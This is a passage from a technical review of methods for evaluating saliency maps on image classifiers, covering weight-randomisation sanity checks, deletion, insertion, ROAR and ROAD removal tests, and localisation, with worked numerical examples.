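Guided backpropagation ties with Grad-CAM in one column and is far behind it in another. The studies used different weights and did not all replace removed pixels with the same thing, so comparing 54.5 with the 41 for RISE does not show that the ratio rule is better.

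In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) avoid small denominators by dividing by the number of inputs instead of the sum of their contributions. They first multiply each input's contribution by the relevance of the unit that receives it. The total is then correct up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect how pixels compare with each other.

The addition in a residual block also causes a problem here, because relevance that passes through the two branches can end up on very different scales. When Nyiri and Gibaru simply added the branches, artefacts appeared in the map. They attribute similar artefacts in earlier work mostly to the projections, which have to spread each output over a grid twice as wide. They therefore rescale each branch so that its total relevance is the same at the start of the block as at the end. This requires dividing by the branch's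 total, which can be close to zero when positive and negative relevance cancel. They acknowledge that the skip connection is the exception to their claim that they avoid small divisors.

### Which score to explain

All the methods so far explain a single output, usually the logit of the winning class, but the prediction depends on how that logit compares with the others. Bassi and colleagues point out that a background can change the prediction by lowering the logits of the other classes, and a map for the winning logit may not show this.

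Suppose a photograph with a savannah background has a zebra logit of 7 and a horse logit of 5, and that removing the savannah would raise the horse logit to 9 but leave the zebra logit unchanged. The network predicts "zebra" only because of the savannah, but a perfectly faithful map of the zebra logit would leave the savannah blank.

One can instead start from a quantity that includes the competing classes, such as

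η = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the predicted probability of the class. With only two classes, η is simply the difference between their logits. Here it is 7 − 5 = 2 with the savannah and 7 − 9 = −2 without it, so a faithful map of η would highlight the grass. Bassi and colleagues use η to train networks, including ResNets, to ignore backgrounds. For each training image they explain η for the class with the lowest logit, which lets a single map register a background's influence on all the classes.

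## Does a saliency map depend on what the network has learned?

If a saliency map explains a network's prediction, a network that has learned something different should usually produce a different map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes two tests of this requirement. Each removes what a network has learned and checks whether its maps change.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

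The first test replaces trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the layer that computes the logits and working back towards the pixels. After each step, one computes a new map for the same photograph and compares it with the original map. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, to show which layers the map depends on.

The second test trains a new network on images with shuffled labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7. The network can only memorise these labels. Adebayo and colleagues' networks predicted more than 95% of the shuffled training labels correctly but did no better than guessing on new images. If saliency maps depend on what a network has learned, the maps for these networks should differ from those for a network trained on the true labels.

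Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an ImageNet-trained Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and of small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They ran the label test only on the small networks, and neither test included a ResNet.

Two of the four similarity measures are rank correlations of the pixel scores, one with the signs and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. All four were close to zero between gradient maps and random noise.

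| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more disconnected patches |
| Integrated Gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained | Signs changed, but the object's outline remained |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Changed, but most of the digit still highlighted |

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the measure keeps the signs of the attributions. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised when signs were kept, but stayed high when they were ignored. The bird in the photograph was still visible in the unsigned map after several more steps of randomisation. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the photograph and the baseline, so the photograph remains visible in the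 map even when the gradient is random.

Grad-CAM also passes less clearly than the table suggests. Adebayo and colleagues judged that its maps changed, but the SSIM between the new maps and the originals was about as high as for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large blank areas, so two of them may get a high SSIM even if they highlight different regions.

The result for guided backpropagation needs correcting because a bug in the original code kept the maps identical when the early layers were randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but they also found that the maps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer of VGG-16. The last layer computes the logits, so this is enough to rule out the method as an explanation of why the network chose one class over another.

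### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier and no training data, so its output contains no information about how a network makes decisions. Adebayo and colleagues found that this output closely resembles some saliency maps, particularly those from guided backpropagation. A bird's outline in a saliency map therefore doesn't show that the network recognised the bird by its shape, because an edge detector produces the same outline.

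A saliency map can highlight edges even if the network is untrained. Suppose a network slides one filter, (−1, 2), along a row of pixels, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. For the pixels 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, the filter gives 5, 5, −3, 1, 1. The ReLU sets the −3 to zero, so no gradient passes through that position. The gradients of the sum with respect to the four middle pixels are 1, 2, −1 and 1. Only the two pixels beside the edge stand out, because in uniform areas the same ReLUs are active around every pixel. Adebayo and colleagues show this effect for a 3×3 filter and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

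They also applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The map from a copy with random weights was virtually indistinguishable from the original, so a doctor couldn't have told which came from the trained network.

### Why guided backpropagation barely changes

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation partially recovers the input image, and that this recovery is unrelated to the network's decision.

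An image of two pixels, (3, 1), shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has eight filters, one for every pair of the numbers −1, 0 and 1 except (0, 0). The image activates four of them: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). These add up to (3, 1), the image itself. The next layer then weights each filter by +1 or −1 at random. The true gradient adds some filters and subtracts others, so over many random draws it averages (0, 0). Guided backpropagation discards the filters with negative weights, so it averages (1.5, 0.5), a dimmer copy of the image. With many filters, a single draw would usually come close to this average.

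Sixt and colleagues found similar behaviour in other methods that modify the backward pass, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with the z⁺ rule. Because this rule counts only positive contributions, it multiplies the relevance at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The resulting map is then the same, apart from its scale, whatever relevance one starts with at the top of the network.

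For example, suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 0.8 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.2 to the second, and the second passes on 0.4 and 0.6. One can start with all the relevance on the first unit (to explain "zebra") or on the second (to explain "horse"):

| Layers passed | Starting from "zebra" | Starting from "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
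| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) |
| 5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.66, 0.34) |

After five layers the two maps are almost identical. Negative entries can prevent this. If each unit instead passes 1.5 to the unit directly below it and −0.5 to the other, the difference between the two maps doubles at every layer.

An identity skip connection slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. If half of the relevance in the example went straight down a skip connection, the difference would shrink to 0.7 of its size at each block instead of 0.4. After ResNet-50's 16 blocks, about 0.3% of the difference would be left.

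Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the relevance at the top of the network with pairs of random vectors, passed each pair back and compared the two resulting directions. For nearly all the modified methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The exceptions were DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and basic LRP, which uses the true gradient. When they randomised ResNet-50's weights, the maps that hardly changed came from the same methods as in VGG-16.

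Guided backpropagation also converged, but the theorem doesn't cover it because discarding negative gradients makes the backward pass non-linear. The theorem is more relevant to Otsuki and colleagues' LRP method for ResNet-50, which combines the z⁺ rule with non-negative shares for the skip connection and the correction. The method's high insertion and deletion scores don't rule out such convergence.

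*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading these maps as pictures of the input information used in a decision, rather than as scores for the pixels. It argues that earlier theories explain known behaviour but predict nothing new. If the proposed reading is right, an unchanged map is less of a problem, but a map that is the same for "zebra" and "horse" still cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

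### Photographs with only one object

A random network and a trained one may also have similar maps because both maps are accurate. If a digit is the only thing in an image, a trained network has nothing else to use, and a random network also responds mostly to the digit. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task therefore confounds the test, and that ImageNet has a milder form of the same problem because many of its photographs show one centred object.

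They designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained network and a random one.

In another task, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso, and the other photograph was a distractor. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlight only the espresso for this network. Both methods highlight both photographs for a ResNet-18 with random weights and for one trained only on ImageNet.

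This shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training, but it doesn't contradict Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that could differ in every layer, and the trained ResNet-18 may have learned to suppress baboons well before its last layer. A more direct test would randomise only the last layer, or compute the map for a different class. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, since both methods pass their version.

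### Noise gets a good score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test and a version of the deletion test rank methods in opposite orders. They used ResNet-50 and two other networks, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when they randomised the weights, but substantially better when they blurred the regions each map scored highest and measured the fall in the class score.

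They trace part of this conflict to the similarity measures. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, σ_AB is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and squared error.

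Noise in a map also lowers the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. If half of a map's variance comes from a stable pattern and half from noise that changes completely with any change to the weights, the correlation between the old and new maps is only 0.5, even when the stable pattern hasn't changed. Gradient maps contain a lot of such noise, so their low similarity after randomisation exaggerates how much they depend on what the network has learned.

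### What survives in a ResNet with random top layers

Randomising the top layers of a network leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful saliency map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives ten activations of 10 and ninety activations of 1. If the ten large ones sum to a positive contribution, the ninety small ones have only about a 9% chance of contributing more, according to Binder and colleagues' formula.

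If only the final linear layer of a ResNet has random weights, each value in its class activation map (CAM) is a randomly weighted sum of the activations Aₖ(i, j) at that position. The typical size of that sum is proportional to √(Σₖ Aₖ(i, j)²), the overall strength of the activations there. If the activations are three times as strong on a zebra as on the grass around it, the zebra's values will typically be three times as large, although the network can no longer recognise zebras. The sign of these values is random, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it would highlight the zebra in about half of the random draws and leave it blank in the other half.

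Skip connections preserve even more, because if we randomise only a block's correction, the block's input still reaches the addition unchanged. Suppose a zebra logit of 10 gets 8 through the skip connection and 2 through the correction. If the random correction contributes −1 instead, the logit falls to 7, but the 8 still comes from the same pixels, so a map that changed completely would be wrong about the altered network.

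Binder and colleagues tested this in ResNet-34 by randomising the last convolution of the last block. For three photographs, the 1,000 logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated, and the LRP maps for the true class barely changed. The part of each map that came through the skip connection stayed practically the same. The part from the residual branch changed strongly but was too weak to affect the whole map much.

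This is a small demonstration on one layer. Other ResNets may depend more on their last correction, as Longon's generated images suggest for ResNet-18.

The full test randomises the weights block by block, working backwards through the network. The identity skip connections preserve the input to a stage's later blocks only until the test randomises the projection at the start of the stage. Even a random projection mixes channels but not positions, so strong activations on the zebra tend to stay strong in the same place.

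Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest leaving out the part of a map that comes through the skip connections, but this would require a different test for each architecture.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix these problems with two new versions of the sanity check in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the photograph before comparing it, which reduces the noise. It also randomises the layers from the pixels upwards, so that no intact lower layers remain.

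After averaging, gradient-based maps looked considerably less sensitive to randomisation, as Binder and colleagues would predict, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18, and from 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap. Averaging also changes the method being tested, since an averaged gradient map is a SmoothGrad map. Starting the randomisation at the layers nearest the pixels changes the input to every later layer at the first step, which makes it hard to tell whether a method ignores the last layers.

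The second version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It measures the entropy ξ of each map's values, which is low if most pixels have similar scores and high if the scores are spread out, and computes

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5 when all the weights become random, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a network with random weights gives less certain predictions, so its maps should be more disordered. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on ResNet-18, VGG-16 and a small network. No method was consistently best, and no method's maps became as disordered as random noise.

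This score also has a weakness, because entropy does not depend on where the values are in the map. If randomisation moved the bright patch from the zebra to the grass, the entropy would stay the same and the score would be 0, as if the map had not changed.

### What a pass or a failure justifies

If a network's logits change substantially and a method's map stays the same, the map cannot explain the change. Skip connections in a ResNet can preserve the logits, so one has to check first that they changed. A failure applies only to the layers, task and similarity measure in the test. Evidence from several networks, including ResNet-50, indicates that guided backpropagation ignores the last layers, and there is a theoretical explanation for this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting saliency methods, still uses guided backpropagation as the standard example of a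 failure.

A faithful method must pass this test, but passing is far from enough to show that a method is faithful. For example, a faulty program that returned the gradient of the horse logit instead of the zebra logit would easily pass, because that gradient also depends on the learned weights.

Recent papers often use the test to support a new classifier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a vision transformer layer by layer and reports two correlations between the maps before and after, and a few example maps. This is reasonable evidence that the maps depend on the weights. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, make a stronger claim. They trained a small network with residual blocks to recognise hand signs, and say that Grad-CAM, with deletion, insertion and weight-randomisation checks, "confirms that predictions follow the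 signing hand". Only the deletion and insertion checks could support this. If the network had learned to recognise signs by the classroom wall behind them, a faithful map would highlight the wall and still pass the randomisation check, because it would change when the weights became random.

A collapsed map for a single photograph is even weaker evidence. In the CAM example, Grad-CAM left the zebra blank in about half of the random draws and highlighted it in the rest, so one blank map could be due to chance. A convincing test would use many photographs, with several random draws for each, and compare the maps before Grad-CAM removes the negative values.

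## Does removing the highlighted pixels change the prediction as the map implies?

Randomisation tests show only whether a map depends on the learned weights. A more direct check is to remove the map's highest-scoring pixels and see whether the class score falls. *RISE* (2018), which introduced the saliency method of that name, proposed deletion and insertion scores for this purpose. Comparing maps with outlines drawn by people, as researchers had often done, can't show what caused the network's decision.

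To calculate a deletion score, one removes pixels from most to least important and records the probability of the class after each step. The score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. Removing a pixel means overwriting it, for example with black, grey or the matching pixel from a blurred copy of the photograph.

Suppose two maps rank the four quarters of a zebra photograph differently. Here is the zebra probability as the quarters disappear:

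| Share removed | Map A's order | Map B's order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One quarter | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Half | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Three quarters | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.29 | 0.65 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for map A is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.29, where the numbers in brackets are the average heights of the four strips. A smaller area is better, so map A performs better on this test.

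Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. If map B's order is the reverse of map A's, restoring the quarters in A's order produces the same images as removing them in B's order, but in reverse. Map A's insertion score then equals map B's deletion score, 0.65, and its insertion-minus-deletion score is 0.65 − 0.29 = 0.36.

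Both scores use only the order in which a map ranks the pixels, so a map that gives two regions 0.51 and 0.49 scores the same as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Both scores also measure the effect of large changes, so a gradient map can be exactly right about small changes and still rank the pixels badly for removal.

### The damage done by the holes

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph with holes is an off-distribution input. A ResNet trained on intact photographs may assign "zebra" a lower probability because of the holes themselves, even if its original prediction did not depend on the removed pixels.

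In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, but the original network couldn't use it.

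The arrangement of the removed pixels matters too. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) reports that scattered noise disrupted a network's prediction more than fine changes to the detailed region. A map made of scattered dots could therefore get a good deletion score just because the pixels it removes are scattered. In the ResNet-50 comparison by Otsuki and colleagues, guided backpropagation had a better deletion score than Grad-CAM (5.7 against 12.6, out of 100) but a far worse insertion score (11.5 against 49.7).

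Insertion is also problematic because its first and most influential steps use images that are almost entirely blank. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) therefore prefers deletion, whose first steps use images close to the original photograph. It also found that dividing the image into a finer grid improved a map's deletion score, while a coarser grid improved its insertion score. The same method can therefore look better or worse depending on its resolution and which score one reports.

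### Retraining the network after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They compute a map for every training and test photograph, replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered photographs. The new network is therefore tested on the same kind of images it was trained on. If the removed pixels were the important ones, it should be much less accurate. They trained five networks for each method and percentage, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs.

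They compared each method with a random order and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network:

| Method | Compared with a random order |
|---|---|
| Gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation | Worse |
| The same three methods with squared scores | Slightly better |
| SmoothGrad | Worse |
| SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad | Far better |

SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0, while the other two methods give it 9.

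Squaring the scores improved the results for the three basic methods. Squaring doesn't change the order of positive scores, so their original results were probably poor partly because strongly negative scores were ranked last instead of being treated as important. This fits Murphy and Shrestha's finding that the size of SmoothGrad scores is much more informative than their sign. But even with squared scores, the basic methods were only slightly better than a random order.

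ROAR's drawback is that it tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original ResNet recognises zebras only by their stripes, and a faithful map marks the stripes. Once the stripes are removed, the retrained network can learn to use the savannah instead. Its accuracy then barely falls, so the faithful map scores poorly.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. To check that ROAR can detect a bad ranking, they made artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative, and removed the useless inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless inputs were gone.

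However, that experiment tests whether a ranking matches which pixels are informative about the label in the data, and these aren't always the pixels a particular network uses. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example with two-pixel images whose label depends only on the first pixel. A rule that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible ROAR score without using any information about the network.

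### Filling the holes from their surroundings

Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the holes, so accuracy can stay high because the map was good. If a map marks exactly the zebra, removing those pixels leaves a zebra-shaped hole, and the new network can learn that such holes mean "zebra".

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leakage strongly affects the results of removal tests. Its alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the holes by filling them from neighbouring pixels and adding noise. For example, if two adjacent pixels are missing between values of 10 and 40, making each the average of its two neighbours gives 20 and 30. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), the noisy filling stops a network from using the shape of the hole to predict the class.

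ROAD doesn't retrain the network, so it tests the one the map explains. Rong and colleagues report that it also reduces computation by up to 99% and makes different removal tests agree more often.

The filled photographs can still be unusual. A smooth grey patch in the middle of a zebra has no sharp border, but real zebras don't have such patches. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) therefore uses ROAD alongside deletion and insertion, and describes it as a way to reduce some of the artefacts, but not all the effects of the change in distribution.

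Filling holes from their surroundings may also favour maps that mark compact regions. Isolated pixels often have nearly the same colours as their neighbours, so filling them in almost restores the original photograph, whereas filling in a large region removes all the detail inside it. A map that marks isolated pixels would therefore get a worse score even if the network used those pixels most.

### Changing pixels instead of removing them

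Nieradzik and Stephani (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, replace pixel removal with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to mislead the network. They included artificial maps as sanity checks and report that, of the measures they compared, only theirs passed every check.

SmoothGrad ranked first among the 16 kinds of map tested with small perturbations, but in ROAR its original version did worse than a random ordering of pixels. Differences in how the two studies implemented SmoothGrad or handled negative scores may explain part of this conflict. The tests also differ in what they measure, since small perturbations show how sensitive the network is to a pixel, whereas ROAR shows how much information about the class is lost when the pixel is removed.

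The adversarial approach may favour gradient-based maps, because adversarial attacks usually calculate their perturbations from the gradient too. Adversarial images are also off-distribution in their own way, even when a person can't see the difference. This test therefore seems better suited to maps of sensitivity than to maps meant to show what each region contributed.

### Better scores without more information

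The shape of a removed region can affect ROAR far more than any information about the network. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs at random: as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. They then retrained a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
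| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither method uses the network or the photograph's content, but the rectangle scores much better because it removes whole structures. Scattered removal leaves a visible pixel near almost every missing one. A random order that only removes scattered pixels is therefore a weak control, and some methods may beat it just by marking connected regions.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing saliency maps, which makes the regions they mark more compact. They used ResNet-18 on two collections of small images and ResNet-50 on the birds, with nine kinds of map and three removal percentages, which gave 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each value in a map with the largest one nearby gave similar results (74 and 76). Some of the improvements were small, and Grad-CAM maps, which are already coarse, showed no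 clear pattern. Among the unblurred maps, smoothness accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods.

Blurring a map can't add information about the network, because the blurring program's only input is the map. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score alone is not evidence that a map contains more information about the network.

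That conclusion is correct, but a map can become more accurate without gaining information. If a thermometer always reads 10 degrees too high, subtracting 10 gives a better reading without a new measurement. Similarly, blurring may remove noise from a map whose broad pattern is right. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of a bias in the test, because they contain no pattern for the processing to reveal.

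An ablation by Otsuki and colleagues raises the same problem for ordinary insertion and deletion scores. Rounding their maps to eight levels, which adds no information about the network, raised the insertion-minus-deletion score on ResNet-50 from 0.376 to 0.510. The insertion score rose from 0.442 to 0.543, and the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.066 to 0.033. The paper gives no confidence interval, but a change this large across 1,000 photographs is unlikely to be due to chance.

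Otsuki and colleagues added the rounding because the original maps concentrated too much on irrelevant regions, and they take the better scores as evidence of better maps. But rounding can change the order of removal only by creating ties. If pixel scores run from 0 to 1, each level is 0.125 wide, so pixels scoring 0.10, 0.06 and 0.01 all fall in the lowest level.

The order of tied pixels then depends on the sorting program. Many programs would keep them in their original order, row by row, so the pixels would be removed in connected strips instead of scattered dots. Otsuki and colleagues' definition of the scores doesn't specify how to order ties, so this is only a possible explanation. Shuffling the tied pixels and recalculating the scores would test it. Rounding the maps from Grad-CAM and the other methods would also show how much of the new method's lead comes from its propagation rule.

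### How stable are the rankings?

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether removal tests give consistent results. They used a small convolutional network without skip connections, trained on CIFAR-10, and compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 images. They removed up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most important or the least important.

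When the most important pixels were removed first, the best method depended on what replaced them. Gradient times input did best with the average colour, and SHAP, a method based on how credit is shared in cooperative games, did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were removed first, the edge detector and a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation did best, and gradient times input came last.

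The edge detector did well because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas removes little that distinguishes one class from another. A map can therefore pass this test without any information about the network.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order for every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same and about 0 if it is random. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The test may be at fault, or one method may really be more faithful for frogs and another for ships. In either case, the best method on average may not be the best for a particular photograph.

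Results for single photographs also vary widely in larger networks. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports an average insertion score of 0.50 for RISE on ImageNet, with a spread of 0.26. RISE had the best insertion score in that comparison, but DeepLIFT and LRP with the ε-rule tied for the best deletion score (0.014, against 0.044 for RISE).

A study of breast scans from September 2026 shows how much the replacement matters. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies magnetic resonance images as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They replaced patches with black, white or the lowest intensity in the image. They also used attention masking, which makes the transformer leave a patch out of its calculations altogether. These are the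 deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly changes across the four tests, so the tests would seem to agree if we looked only at that score. But the score for a random order changes a great deal. The 95% confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and a random order overlap with black patches but are far apart with attention masking. The black and white values lay outside the range of the real scans, so black patches probably disrupted the prediction wherever they were.

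Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on what replaces the removed pixels, but their figures only partly support this. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, a method designed for transformers, were the best two with all four replacements. Which of the two ranked first varied, but their intervals overlapped each time. The replacement more clearly affected whether the test could distinguish good maps from a random order.

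The choice of class also mattered. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. It then did worse than methods that use only the transformer's attention, which don't depend on the class. A method that makes class-specific maps can therefore score better than one that doesn't, for reasons unrelated to how well it traces the network's calculations.

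The study used only 116 test scans, and the classifier was right 57% of the time. A ResNet also has no equivalent of attention masking, because a convolution needs a number at every position. Tests on ResNets therefore need a replacement value for each removed pixel, and *EvalAttAI* (2023) warns that the choice of value can drastically alter a network's accuracy in unintended ways.

Rankings on ResNet-50 also depend on how a test treats negative scores. In Murphy and Shrestha's comparison, Blur-IG came first of eight methods when they ranked pixels by absolute score, but fifth when they counted only positive scores. Studies also differ in how many pixels they remove. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies remove every pixel, while some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

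Even careful tests may disagree, because sometimes no single map is right for every removal. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) compare ten measures of faithfulness and try to find a map that is optimal for all of them. Their proof assumes that each region can be given a non-negative score so that adding up the scores ranks every possible set of removed regions by its effect, but such scores don't always exist. Suppose removing region A lowers the zebra probability from 0.9 to 0.4, but removing A and B together lowers it only to 0.7, because B counted against "zebra". The scores would then have to give A and B together a lower total than A alone, which is impossible if none of them is negative.

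Guo and colleagues also train a network to produce maps that do well on these measures. The maps may be useful, but their high scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness because the network was trained to achieve them. An independent test would need different evidence, such as whether the maps highlight a cause that the experimenter planted in the training data.

### What a removal test should report

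A removal test should include scores for at least two controls that don't use the network: a random order and an edge detector. In an insertion test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) found that even a random order scored higher than occlusion in three of four comparisons. For methods that mark compact regions, the random control should include blocks as well as scattered pixels.

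The test should use several replacements for the removed pixels, such as the average colour, a blurred copy and ROAD's noisy filling, with separate results for each. If a method beats the controls with only one replacement, that replacement may be the cause. Insertion and deletion scores should also appear separately, since their difference can hide that one is good and the other poor.

If one method's map is blurred or rounded before the test, the others should be processed the same way. The report should also say how the program ordered pixels with tied scores and treated negative scores. Song and colleagues also recommend publishing a measure of each map's smoothness beside its ROAR score.

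Finally, every average needs a confidence interval. In the ranking by absolute score, Murphy and Shrestha's scores for Blur-IG and their own method differ by only 0.003, but each has a margin of about 0.008, so their order is uncertain. An interval for the difference between the two methods on the same photographs would be more informative than a separate interval for each. If one method scores 0.30 and 0.60 on two photographs and the other scores 0.28 and 0.58, the scores vary widely but the difference is 0.02 both times.

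## Do saliency maps find a known cause, and do they help people predict the network?

Removal tests measure how the network's output changes when pixels are removed, but nobody knows in advance which pixels should matter in an ordinary photograph. Researchers often use the object's outline as a substitute for the right answer. The localisation score is the share of a map's positive attribution that falls inside the outline. If the positive attribution adds up to 6 on a zebra and 2 on the rest of the photograph, the localisation score is 6/8 = 0.75.

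The outline shows where the zebra is, but the network may have used the savannah. If the logit depends on both equally, a faithful map would score about 0.5, while a program that outlined the animal would score 1. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) criticises scores based on object boxes for this reason. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argues that agreement with human judgement is evidence only that a map is plausible.

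Murphy and Shrestha measured localisation for a ResNet-50 on 879 ImageNet photographs. SmoothGrad put 57% of its positive attribution inside the object, Integrated Gradients 52% and the plain gradient 49%. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how large the objects are, because a map that spread attribution evenly would score the object's share of the photograph. Although SmoothGrad localised best, its scores had a correlation of −0.001 with the change in the logit when random sets of pixels were missing, slightly worse than Integrated Gradients.

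Breast scans show a similar gap. In a malignant example from Poolpol and colleagues, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion. But across all the test scans, HiResCAM, a close relative of Grad-CAM, had a clearly worse deletion score with attention masking (0.417 against 0.336).

A stronger test controls what the network can use, so that the experimenter knows at least part of the right answer.

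### Objects pasted onto scenes

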